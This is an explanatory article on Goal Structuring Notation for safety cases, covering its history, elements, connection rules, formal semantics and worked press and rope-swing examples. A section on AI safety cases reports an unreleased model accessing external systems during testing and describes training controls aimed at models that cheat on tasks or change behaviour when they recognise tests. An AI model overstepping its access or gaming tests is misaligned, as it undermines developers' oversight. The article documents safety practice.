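# Goal Structuring Notation for safety cases and how machine-generated claim databases map onto it

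## Safety cases and the claims they make

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that build or run railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices write them to persuade regulators, customers and themselves that the risks are low enough. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents these arguments as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Engineers have drawn GSN diagrams since the 1990s. Software, including large language models, can now also write the claims as records in a table or database, which can then be turned into a GSN diagram.

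A safety case is one type of assurance case, which can make the same kind of argument about any property of a system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines GSN, mentions security cases alongside safety cases.

Suppose a parent hangs a rope swing from a tree and wants to convince a neighbor that the neighbor's children can use it. "The swing will safely hold any one child this summer" is a claim, a statement that can be true or false. The rope maker's load rating and a tree surgeon's letter about the branch are evidence, records of a test, inspection or analysis that the parent offers in support of a claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this case, the swing can fail at the rope, the branch or the knot, and each will hold five times the weight of the heaviest child, so the swing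 will hold. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". The smaller claims may need support of their own, and the chain should end in evidence.

The words "given use" and "given environment" also limit the argument. The parent has argued only that the swing is safe for one child at a time, this summer. The argument doesn't cover three children on the swing together, or a rope that has spent a winter in the rain.

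### Evidence without argument

Now suppose the parent hands over a folder containing the load rating, the tree surgeon's letter and a photograph of the finished swing. Even if every document is genuine, the neighbor still has to guess what each one is meant to show, and may not notice that none of them covers the strength of the knot. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance*, a paper on safety-critical software, divides a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence. According to the paper, a safety case can fail in two ways, because argument without evidence is unfounded and "Evidence without argument is unexplained".

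Kelly (2003), a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote that companies in Europe had once shown safety by complying with prescriptive codes, but that regulators increasingly expected them to present their own reasoned argument. Kelly found that safety cases often communicated these arguments poorly.

AI developers have the same difficulty. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote a template for arguing that an AI model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template places evidence directly under that claim, with no reasoning to connect them. The objection is fair, because test results alone cannot establish "no risk". The safety case also has to explain why a model that fails those particular tests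 could not succeed at any other attack.

### Where GSN came from

According to Feakins and colleagues, the United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for its nuclear industry. For decades afterwards, engineers wrote safety arguments almost entirely as narrative text. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the University of York's account of its own research for a national assessment of British universities, describes these arguments as unclear, badly structured and hard to follow.

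York's first attempt at a remedy was the ASAM ("A Safety Argument Manager") project. The researchers tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work directly. In the 1950s Toulmin had analyzed arguments into a claim, the data offered for it, and a warrant, the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. For the swing, the data is the load rating, the claim is that the rope will hold, and the warrant is that this maker's ratings are reliable. The scheme describes a single step well, but the industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels, from the whole system down to individual parts.

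In the early 1990s the follow-on project, ASAM-II, therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering. In goal-based methods such as KAOS, engineers state what a system must achieve and break each goal into smaller ones. This ancestry probably explains why GSN calls a claim a "goal", which puzzles newcomers.

Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register and other partners tried the notation in pilot projects. The trials were promising but inconsistent, because nobody had yet written a definitive account of what the symbols meant. Kelly provided one in a 1998 doctoral thesis, along with a step-by-step method for building an argument. The notation then spread through military aerospace and air traffic control, and later through rail, cars and medical devices. The University of York reports that, by about 2013, the software firm Adelard estimated that 75% of UK military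 aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

York's account argues for the value of its own research, so it emphasizes the successes. It quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's public inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which called GSN "a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". The inquiry also criticized consultants for producing oversized GSN charts that had become an end in themselves.

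A group of industrial and academic users wrote the GSN community standard between 2007 and 2011, and published Version 1 in November 2011. Version 2, published in January 2018, made clarifications and small corrections. Version 3, published in May 2021, changed more. It developed the notation for splitting a large argument into modules, added a way to mark the points where an author argues for confidence in a step, and provided for counter-arguments. In May 2026, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard* page still listed Version 3 as the latest.

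### GSN, CAE and structured prose

The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield developed at Adelard. Both notations draw on Toulmin's work, and both lead from a top claim down to evidence. CAE has the three kinds of element in its name, and its argument element explains how the material below supports the claim above. GSN puts that explanation in an element called a strategy, and adds separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. A GSN diagram can therefore show more of what an argument depends on, but readers have more symbols to learn. Structured prose, which sets out numbered claims and sub-claims as text, needs no special symbols, but readers have to reconstruct the connections themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for defense projects, warns that textual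 arguments are often incomplete or rest on unstated assumptions. It also advises readers not to regard safety cases in other forms as inferior, and warns that a badly made diagram may give "an unrealistic impression of rigour". One practical advantage of GSN for claims written by software is that the standard specifies which elements may connect to which, so a program has definite rules to follow.

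### Why AI developers promise safety cases

The simplest argument for the safety of an AI model is that it is too weak to do serious harm. A developer tests the model on dangerous tasks and reports that it fails. AISI, the AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that such arguments were enough for severe risks like irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. Much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence. A developer would have to show, for instance, that its safeguards hold even when the model tries to defeat them.

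That change is already under way in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier training run (frontier models match or exceed the most capable general-purpose models) and tightened its internal controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After an incident like that, a developer can no longer use "the model cannot do it" as a top-level argument for that risk.

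Safety cases also suit a field without settled methods. A regulator cannot easily write one checklist for companies that take different technical approaches, but each company can argue from its own design. AISI noted that Anthropic's safety policy already sketched "affirmative cases" for its more capable models, and that Google DeepMind's policy listed a safety case, checked by a team that tries to break it, as one of its conditions for deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* proposed that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation.

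In the same statement, AISI said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because every method of controlling such models rested on unsolved research problems. AISI planned to write "sketches" instead, which would assume the results of experiments that nobody had run. It was also unsure how much structure would help. Notations such as GSN and CAE offer a standard way to set out an incomplete argument, but most of the crucial details would still depend on scientific debate about experiments.

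Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that AI researchers justify their approach by citing the record of safety cases in industries like aviation, but much of the AI work argues only that a finished model is fit to release. Those industries start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The three researchers point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they did not crash in tests. If AI developers use the term without following the method, the record of other industries does not support their safety cases.

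### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI partly met this objection on September 28, 2026, when it published guidelines that apply before a model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards the better attempts.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behavior emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The company has committed to working toward safety cases but does not present its current documents as finished ones.

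The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the contents in detail. The technical part has three layers:

- Alignment training, meaning efforts to prevent bad behavior from forming. Staff and software review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior.
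- Containment. Engineers harden both the isolated environments where models run and the research systems around them, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models do.
- Monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Before a run, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI is to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw. After a serious incident, the company is to publish its findings. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place internally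 when it announced them.

Most items on this list are controls and review duties. To turn them into an argument, OpenAI would have to state what each control is supposed to establish. For example, "Monitoring detects the known kinds of misbehavior" is a claim, and the monitor's measured detection rate would be evidence for it. The dissent report is closest to established safety-case practice, since its author has to attack the reasoning as well as check that the paperwork exists.

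### What the law requires

Current law requires less than a safety case. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. On this description, a company could disclose its practices and test results without writing down the chain of claims that leads from them to "this model is acceptably safe".

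OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices correspond to the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. The September guidelines, which are the company's own policy, extend to training.

### Why store claims in a database and then draw them

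Frameworks, test reports and incident reviews all contain claims, and a large developer soon has more of them than anyone can hold in mind. One response is to collect them in a claim database. The term has no standard definition. As a working definition, a claim database is a store of claims in which each record points to evidence, to other claims or to both. It is machine-generated when software or a language model writes the records. A claim table is the same thing set out in rows, one claim to a row. For the swing it might look like this:

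| ID | Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The swing will safely hold any one child this summer | C2, C3, C4 |
| C2 | The rope will hold five times the heaviest child's weight | Maker's load rating |
| C3 | The branch will hold five times the heaviest child's weight | Tree surgeon's letter |
| C4 | The knot will hold five times the heaviest child's weight | Nothing yet |

A four-row table is easy to follow without a diagram, but in a table of several hundred rows, a reader has to trace the argument from row to row through the last column. A diagram puts C1 at the top with its three supporting claims beneath it, and clearly shows that C4 has nothing under it. The Ministry of Defence recommends drawing the diagram early in a project so that managers can see which claims still lack evidence and plan the work to supply it.

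A diagram also helps people focus their disagreements on the relevant part of an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a machine whose designers have assigned its primary protection system to safety integrity level 4 and its secondary system to level 2. These levels specify how dependable a safety function has to be. A reviewer could overlook the assignments in a long report. With the argument laid out in a diagram, the reviewer can reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that the levels suit the hazards, and the designers may have to add a justification.

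The working group also says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A diagram does not always show what is missing, and the Ministry of Defence warns that reviewers find it harder to spot an omission than to examine what is present. If the parent had never entered C4 in the table, the diagram would show a claim about the swing resting on two well-supported claims about the rope and the branch, with no sign that the knot had been left out.

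## The elements of a GSN diagram and the rules for connecting them

A GSN diagram uses six kinds of element, each with its own shape and its own rule for wording the text inside. The sample texts in this table come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group.

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Required wording | Sample text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States one claim | A sentence that can be true or false | System X can tolerate single component failures |
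| Strategy | Parallelogram | Describes how supporting goals establish their parent goal | A brief description of the approach | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to an item of evidence | A noun phrase | Fault Tree for Hazard H1 |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Defines or limits the scope of a goal or strategy | A noun phrase for a reference, a full sentence for an explanation | All identified system hazards |
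| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | States something the argument relies on and deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Gives a reason for including or wording a goal or strategy as it stands | A full sentence | Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach |

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. "SIL" stands for safety integrity level.

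The wording rules follow from the purpose of each element. A goal has to be a sentence because nobody can agree or disagree with a phrase like "single component failures". A solution is a noun phrase because it only points to evidence. "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" names a document but makes no claim about its results, so an author who wants to make one also needs a goal. Context can be a noun phrase that refers the reader to a document, such as "System implementation activities (Ref Y)", or a sentence that explains a term, such as "The contractors for this project are 'BTR Construction'".

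Each goal may contain only one claim. The working group gives "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" as an example that needs two goals. If both claims shared a goal, evidence about one kind of fault would appear to support both. A single claim can also be ambiguous. "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe" has at least five correct readings, because its subject could be any of several sets of requirements or the work of developing them. Words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "timely" need a context element that defines them in a verifiable way.

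Authors sometimes put the right text in the wrong element. The working group shows a claim about a system's failure rate with "System Fault Tree" attached as context. The fault tree supports the claim, so it should be a solution. In another diagram, the context reads "System has no common mode failures". The failure-rate claim depends on that statement, and nobody has supported it, so the statement should be an assumption.

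A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has left out the argument beneath it. In the rope-swing table, the claim about the knot would be an undeveloped goal. Every element has an identifier, such as G1 or Sn1. Identifiers were optional until Version 3 made them mandatory, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides on the changes, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021).

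### The ten permitted connections

GSN has two kinds of connection. SupportedBy is a line with a solid arrowhead, and InContextOf is a line with a hollow one. Connections can start only from a goal or a strategy, and the standard permits these ten:

| From | To goal | To strategy | To solution | To context | To assumption | To justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | SupportedBy | SupportedBy | SupportedBy | InContextOf | InContextOf | InContextOf |
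| Strategy | SupportedBy | Not permitted | Not permitted | InContextOf | InContextOf | InContextOf |

An arrow from G1 to G2 means that G2 supports G1. This can confuse newcomers because the reasoning runs in the opposite direction, from the support to the claim. By convention, authors put supporting elements below the claim and contextual elements to its left and right.

The standard does not allow a strategy to connect directly to a solution. The author has to put a goal between them stating what the evidence shows. Practice is less strict, and Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a web page from the firm that sells the GSN editor ASCE, describes a solution as evidence in support of "the goal or strategy".

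### What a diagram asserts

Suppose that goals G2 and G3 sit under goal G1. The diagram then asserts that if G2 and G3 are both true, G1 is true. In logical notation:

(G2 ∧ G3) ⇒ G1

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The working group treats the two arrows as one indivisible connection, so neither G2 nor G3 has to be enough on its own. The implication can still fail when both are true. For example, a swing with a strong rope and a strong branch is unsafe if the knot slips.

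The implication runs in only one direction. If G2 is false, the diagram no longer gives a reason to believe G1, but G1 may still be true. The swing might hold even if nobody has checked the knot.

The same rule applies to evidence. A connection from a goal to one solution represents the claim that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. When a goal connects to two solutions, the claim is only that the two together are sufficient.

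Readers can easily misread a goal with two strategies beneath it. Suppose that strategy S1 leads from G1 to G2 and G3, while strategy S2 leads from G1 to G4 and G5. This looks like two separate ways to prove G1, but the working group states that the argument needs both. The diagram asserts:

(G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4 ∧ G5) ⇒ G1

Core GSN has no way to show that two independent arguments are each sufficient. The notation has a symbol for a choice between supporting goals, but it belongs to reusable argument patterns, and authors have to make the choice before they deliver the finished argument.

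A strategy describes a step in the argument without adding to its logic. If an author deletes S1 and connects G2 and G3 directly to G1, the diagram asserts exactly what it did before. The working group compares a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra:

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

(Divide both sides by y)

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

A reader can use the note to check the step, which works only if y is not zero. The example omits that condition. In GSN, the author would record "y is not zero" as an assumption attached to the strategy.

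An author cannot properly support a claim written inside a strategy's parallelogram, and a reviewer may never notice that it needs support. One of Adelard's sample strategies reads "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards". Under the working group's rules, that is a claim, so it needs its own goal, with evidence that the wiring conforms.

### How far context, assumptions and justifications reach

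Context attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath that goal. If the author defines "the press" at the top of a diagram, the definition applies to everything below, and nothing there may contradict it. Assumptions work the same way, so an assumption attached to a strategy covers the step that the strategy describes and everything below it, but not the argument under a neighboring strategy.

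When an author removes a strategy, any assumption attached to it must move. The obvious place is the parent goal, but if that goal has a second strategy, the assumption will then cover that strategy's argument too. The author may instead have to attach the assumption separately to each goal that needs it.

A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. It explains why the author included a claim or worded it a certain way, but it doesn't change what the claim means. To use the same justification elsewhere, the author has to repeat it or draw another connection to it.

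Inherited context saves repetition, but it can also hide a change in meaning. In the working group's example, "software" at the top of a diagram might cover everything that runs on a machine, while a few levels down it might cover only the application software. Each step can look reasonable on its own even though the diagram contains no argument about the operating system.

### Why a goal structure has no loops but is not always a tree

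The working group defines a goal structure as a directed acyclic graph, which means that each connection is an arrow and that following the arrows from an element never leads back to it. Without the rule against cycles, an author could support G1 with G2, G2 with G3, and G3 with G1, and all three goals would appear to have support without any evidence.

In GSN, one goal or solution can support several parents, and a structure can have more than one top goal. A GSN structure therefore need not be a tree, in which every element except the top one has exactly one parent. For example, the tree surgeon's letter could support both "The branch will hold five times the heaviest child's weight" and "The tree is free of disease". The author can draw one circle for the letter, with an arrow from each goal to it.

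Sharing a goal takes more care than sharing a document, because a goal with two parents inherits context and assumptions from both, and the two sets have to be compatible. If one parent goal is about a swing for one child and the other is about a swing for two, a shared goal such as "The rope is strong enough for the expected load" has a different meaning under each parent.

### Building a goal structure for a factory press

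The working group uses a fictional automated press as an example to explain how to build a goal structure. The example follows a six-step method from Kelly's thesis. A smaller version of the example uses every core element except a justification.

The author begins with the top goal, G1, which claims that the press is acceptably safe to operate at a particular plant. The author then gives the basis for that claim in three context elements, which refer to documents about the press's design, its operation and the plant. The author doesn't define "acceptably safe", because the argument below G1 will show what it means for this press.

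The author then chooses how to argue for G1. Strategy S1 addresses all the identified operating hazards, and strategy S2 addresses compliance with safety standards and regulations. S1 needs the list of hazards as context, and S2 needs the list of standards. S1 also needs the assumption that the list of hazards is complete, because an argument about only the *identified* hazards would not otherwise show that the press is safe. The original press example has no such assumption, but the working group uses one elsewhere in the standard that fits here as A1, "All credible hazards have been identified".

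With the strategies in place, the author writes a goal for each hazard. One of them, G3, is about operators' hands getting trapped in the drive machinery. Two further goals support it: a safety cage surrounds the moving parts, and the press stops if anyone tampers with the cage. The author supports the claim about the cage with a claim about the press's design, and supports that claim with an inspection report. As an indented list, with the wording slightly simplified, the structure looks like this:

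- Goal G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate at the Whatford plant
  - Context C1: Press design
  - Context C2: Press operation
  - Context C3: Whatford plant
  - Strategy S1: Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards
    - Context C4: List of identified operating hazards
    - Assumption A1: All credible hazards have been identified
    - Goal G2: The hazard of hands trapped by the plunger is sufficiently mitigated (undeveloped)
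    - Goal G3: The hazard of hands trapped by the drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated
      - Goal G8: A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts
        - Goal G10: The design of the press provides adequate protection features
          - Solution Sn11: Inspection report
      - Goal G9: The press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage (undeveloped)
    - Goal G4: The hazard of an upper body trapped by the drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated (undeveloped)
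  - Strategy S2: Argument by compliance with applicable standards and regulations (undeveloped)
    - Context C5: List of applicable standards and regulations

Because G1 needs both strategies, the argument would be incomplete even if the author finished every goal under S1. C1, C2 and C3 apply to the whole structure. A1 covers S1 and everything under it, but not S2.

An indented list works well as long as each element has one parent. If the author developed S2 and used the same inspection report (Sn11) to support a goal about workplace equipment regulations, the list would have to show Sn11 twice, and a reader might mistake the two entries for separate pieces of evidence. The diagram would show Sn11 as one circle with two arrows leading to it.

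### A goal structure as a formal object

The standard sets out its rules in prose and pictures. A draft annex to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a specification from the standards body Object Management Group, calls GSN "a notation but not a modeling language". Software needs a more exact definition. One way to write it is to treat a goal structure as a set of nodes, N, together with:

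- a type for each node: goal, strategy, solution, context, assumption or justification
- an identifier and a text for each node
- a set S of ordered pairs of nodes, where (a, b) means that a has a SupportedBy connection to b
- a set C of ordered pairs of nodes, where (a, b) means that a has an InContextOf connection to b
- a set U of the nodes that carry the undeveloped marker

The rules then become five constraints:

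1. For every pair in S, the two types are goal and goal, goal and strategy, goal and solution, or strategy and goal, in that order.
2. For every pair in C, the first node is a goal or strategy, and the second is a context, assumption or justification.
3. No chain of pairs in S leads from a node back to itself.
4. No two nodes have the same identifier.
5. Every node in U is a goal or a strategy.

C needs no separate rule against loops. Constraint 2 already prevents them, because no connection can leave a context, assumption or justification.

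The constraints determine whether a structure is well formed, but the definition also has to capture what the structure asserts. Take a goal g whose support consists of other goals, p₁ to pₙ, connected to it directly or through strategies. Let A be the assumptions attached to g, to anything above g, or to a strategy directly below g. The structure asserts:

(A ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) ⇒ g

For G1 in the press example, A contains A1, and the supporting goals are G2, G3, G4 and any goals the author later adds under S2.

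A program can also list every goal that has no outgoing SupportedBy connection and no undeveloped marker. This check is not among the five constraints, but it finds goals that the author has probably forgotten to support.

### Where the published software rules differ from the standard

Developers do not have to write these rules from scratch, but they need to check the published versions against the standard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) was written for Version 2. It separates the typed elements and their connections from the shapes that represent them on the page, so that different tools can exchange the same argument. It also lists the types of element that a SupportedBy connection may point to. The list includes strategies, solutions and goals from other modules, but leaves out ordinary goals, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, the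 list would reject the connection from G3 to G8 and most of the other support connections in the press example.

In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) translated Version 3 of the GSN standard into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes, relations and rules that software can reason with. They worked through the whole standard three times and produced 468 assertions and 58 rules. They read words like "can" and "may" as possibilities, and "must" and "should" as restrictions.

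The ontology's online documentation, Bueno Momčilović's *OntoGSN* (2025), shows how hard it is to translate the rules exactly. In the revision from January 2026, four of them differ from the standard:

- The ontology defines the permitted start and end points of a SupportedBy connection separately. Both strategies and solutions are on the lists, so a connection from a strategy to a solution passes, although the standard does not permit it.
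- The rules against loops cover loops of one, two or three elements. A loop of four would get through.
- An assumption passes from an element to a goal directly beneath it, but not to a strategy. If an author attached an assumption to G1 in the press example, it would never reach G2, because S1 is in the way.
- If a goal has a true solution, the goal becomes true. In the standard, a goal with two solutions may need both.

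A program that checks goal structures should therefore test the types at both ends of each connection together and search for loops of any length, both of which are routine graph operations.

### Goal structures that a computer can prove

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, took formalization further. They wanted to build assurance cases for whole families of related products, such as medical infusion pumps with different optional features, and to prove that the reasoning in each case was sound. To do this, they defined a small version of GSN in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. An argument in this version takes one of three forms:

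- `nil`, an empty argument
- `evd`, a goal together with a proof of that goal
- `strategy`, a goal together with a list of smaller arguments beneath it

The name `strategy` is a little misleading because it refers to the step from the smaller arguments to the goal. Murphy and colleagues leave out the parallelogram that describes this step. They consider it essential for readability, but it adds no assurance obligations, so it gives the author nothing more to prove. This agrees with the working group's rule that authors should be able to remove every strategy without changing the logic.

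A step "refines" its goal if the goals directly beneath it, taken together, imply it:

(g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ g

An argument is "deductive" if every step passes this test. A goal with nothing beneath it passes only if it is true without support, so an undeveloped goal normally stops an argument from being deductive.

Murphy and colleagues give an example of what the test requires. An engineer wants to claim that a system has a certain property and has used model checking, a technique in which software searches a model of the system for behavior that violates a specification. The argument needs four goals: the model represents the system, the specification correctly expresses the property, the software found no violations, and the checking procedure is sound. The third goal is not enough alone, because checking a model that does not represent the system provides no evidence about the system.

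This precision comes with restrictions. The Lean version has no separate element for assumptions, so A1 in the press example would have to become another goal. Its arguments are also trees, so a shared goal has to appear as several copies. The biggest difference is that `evd` requires a proof, while a GSN solution can refer to any kind of evidence. An inspection report is not a proof that the press is well designed. The method is therefore better suited to checking the steps between claims than the step from physical evidence to a claim.

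A different approach is to give up the requirement that support be all or nothing. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) interprets a SupportedBy connection as a calculation about confidence. The calculation uses subjective logic, in which an opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor gives an opinion on the supporting claim, p. The assessor also judges how credible the conclusion, c, would be if p were true and how credible it would be if p were false. When there is no uncertainty, the calculation reduces to ordinary probability:

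Pr(c) = Pr(c | p) × Pr(p) + Pr(c | not p) × Pr(not p)

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in p, and thinks c would be 95% likely if p were true and 20% likely if p were false. The assessor's confidence in c is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 87.5%. The standard has no counterpart to the 20% figure, because a diagram doesn't specify what happens when a supporting claim is false. This approach can represent partial support, but someone has to supply and defend the numbers.

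### A correct diagram can contain a bad argument

GSN's connection rules define only which structures are permitted, so an argument that follows them can still be false. The working group gives its advice on good practice separately.

Its own press example shows the difference. G10, the claim that the design provides adequate protection features, supports G8, the claim that a safety cage surrounds the moving parts. Both are goals, the rules permit the connection, and there is an inspection report at the bottom. But G10 does not imply G8, because a press could be adequately protected by a sensor that stops the machine when a hand comes near, and have no cage. A program that checked only the types and connections would accept this step, but a reviewer who read the two claims could reject it and ask for an inspection record that describes the cage.

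## High-level goals and claims supported directly by evidence

GSN draws all claims as rectangles, but the claims at the top of a diagram are of a different kind from those at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as being about a property of a particular object. In a high-level goal, the object is the system, as in "The press is acceptably safe to operate at the Whatford plant". An evidence assertion is a lowest-level goal that states what a test, inspection or analysis showed, and that test, inspection or analysis is its object.

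| | High-level goal | Evidence assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A property of the system | What one item of evidence shows |
| Abstraction | General, with terms such as "acceptably safe" that the argument below spells out | Specific, often a single result |
| Support | Other goals, directly or through a strategy | A solution |
| How a reader checks it | Judge whether the goals beneath it are enough | Open the document and look |

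Many goals fall between high-level goals and claims supported directly by evidence. For example, "A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts" is about the system, but it is concrete enough for an inspector to check.

In the rope-swing table, the maker's load rating directly supports "The rope will hold five times the heaviest child's weight". If the heaviest child weighs 30 kg, an evidence assertion between the two would be "The maker rates this model of rope at 150 kg". The neighbor can confirm that by reading the label. To conclude that the rope on the tree will hold 150 kg, the neighbor must also accept that the parent bought that model, that the rating covers a moving load, and that the rope has not frayed. These conditions are easy to miss when the rating directly supports the claim about the rope.

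The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group considers it best practice for the goal directly above a solution to be an unambiguous assertion about the evidence. Where possible, the solution should cite the relevant section of a report rather than the whole document. If several solutions support one goal, readers may not be able to tell what each contributes, so the working group suggests adding a layer with one goal for each solution. It also warns against taking this too far, for example by writing a separate goal for every unit test when "unit test results" would do.

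### An inconsistency in the standard

The working group writes that evidence assertions differ from higher claims because their subject is "the evidence rather than the system property in question". But its first example, "Hazardous failure rate of hazard X is 1E-5 per hour" (one failure per 100,000 hours), which is supported by a fault tree analysis, is about the system. So is the lowest goal in the press example, "Design of press provides adequate protection features". Another of the working group's examples, "No catastrophic single failures have been identified", fits the definition better because it reports what the analysts found and would remain true even if they had missed such a failure.

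The two kinds of statement can come apart. Suppose a machine is dangerous only when two guards fail during the same operation, and each guard fails once in 1,000 operations. An analyst who assumes that the failures are independent multiplies the two probabilities:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The analysis therefore gives a rate of one in a million. But suppose a power cut disables both guards once in every 10,000 operations. The dangerous condition then occurs about 100 times as often as the analyst calculated. The claim "The rate is one in a million" is false, even though it is still true that the analysis gave that rate.

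An author can avoid the problem by writing both claims and stating what connects them. For example, the first claim might be that a fault tree analysis gave a certain failure rate, and the second that the system has that rate. Getting from the first to the second requires at least three more claims: the fault tree represents the system as built, the failure data for the parts are correct, and the analysis accounts for any event that could disable several parts at once.

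(E ∧ M ∧ D ∧ I) ⇒ G

The longer version needs a larger diagram, and for a minor hazard the shorter one may be good enough. In a claim database, though, it is easy to lose the distinction between goals that describe the evidence and goals that describe the system. A program can find every goal supported by a solution by following the connections, but it has to interpret the text to tell which kind of goal it has found.

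### Working down from the top goal

Kelly's six-step method, which produced the press example, starts with a high-level goal and makes the claims more specific until evidence can support them. The safety case author identifies a goal (step 1), defines its basis (2), identifies a strategy (3), defines the basis for that strategy (4) and elaborates the strategy into new goals (5), then returns to step 1 for each new goal. When a goal is basic enough for a document to support it directly, the author attaches the document as a solution (6).

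The working group advises authors to find a strategy by asking what statements would convince a reader that the goal is true. In the full press example, the strategy of complying with standards leads to three goals, covering British rules on work equipment, the British version of the European Machinery Directive, and IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems.

Authors commonly make a goal more specific by dividing it or by restating it in terms closer to the evidence. For example, they can divide "The system is safe" into a goal for each subsystem. In one of the working group's examples of restatement, "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" becomes a claim that three independent protection systems will shut the plant down if they detect an abnormal condition.

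Getting from the top goal to the press's inspection report takes four passes through the method. The first leads to the hazard of hands getting trapped in the drive machinery, the second to the safety cage, and the third to the adequacy of the design. On the fourth, the author attaches the report. Other branches may need more or fewer passes.

The last goal in this chain does not imply the claim about the cage above it. An evidence assertion such as "The inspector found a cage enclosing the motor, clutch and drive belts" would repair the step. It states the report's finding and supports the claim about the cage much more directly than a general statement about adequate protection.

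### Working up from the evidence

Sometimes the evidence comes first. Engineers may have tested and analyzed a system for years before anyone asks for a safety case, or they may need to update an old one. For these situations the working group adapts Kelly's method into seven steps, which it illustrates with a fault tree analysis:

1. **Identify the evidence.** The author has the fault tree analysis and a second study that lists how each part could fail and how serious the effects would be. It helps to find out why someone commissioned each study, because the original safety requirement often suggests the claim.
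2. **Infer evidence assertions.** The conclusions of the fault tree report support "Hazardous failure rate of hazard X is 1E-5 per hour". The introduction supports a different claim, "Hazard analysis has been conducted to company standard Y". The author draws two solutions, each pointing to its own part of the report.
3. **Derive higher goals.** Together, the two assertions support "Failure rate requirement for hazard X has been achieved".
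4. **Describe the strategy.** The author labels this step as an argument over the "product and process aspects" of the hazard analysis. One assertion gives the result, and the other gives a reason to trust it.
5. **Add context.** The requirement specification belongs here. The report may also contain a model of the system and assumptions about its use, such as the number of operating hours in a year.
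6. **Check back down.** The author rereads the new structure from the top and asks whether the lower goals are really enough. In this example the author might find that the argument also has to show that the analysts were competent and that no single cause could make several parts fail together.
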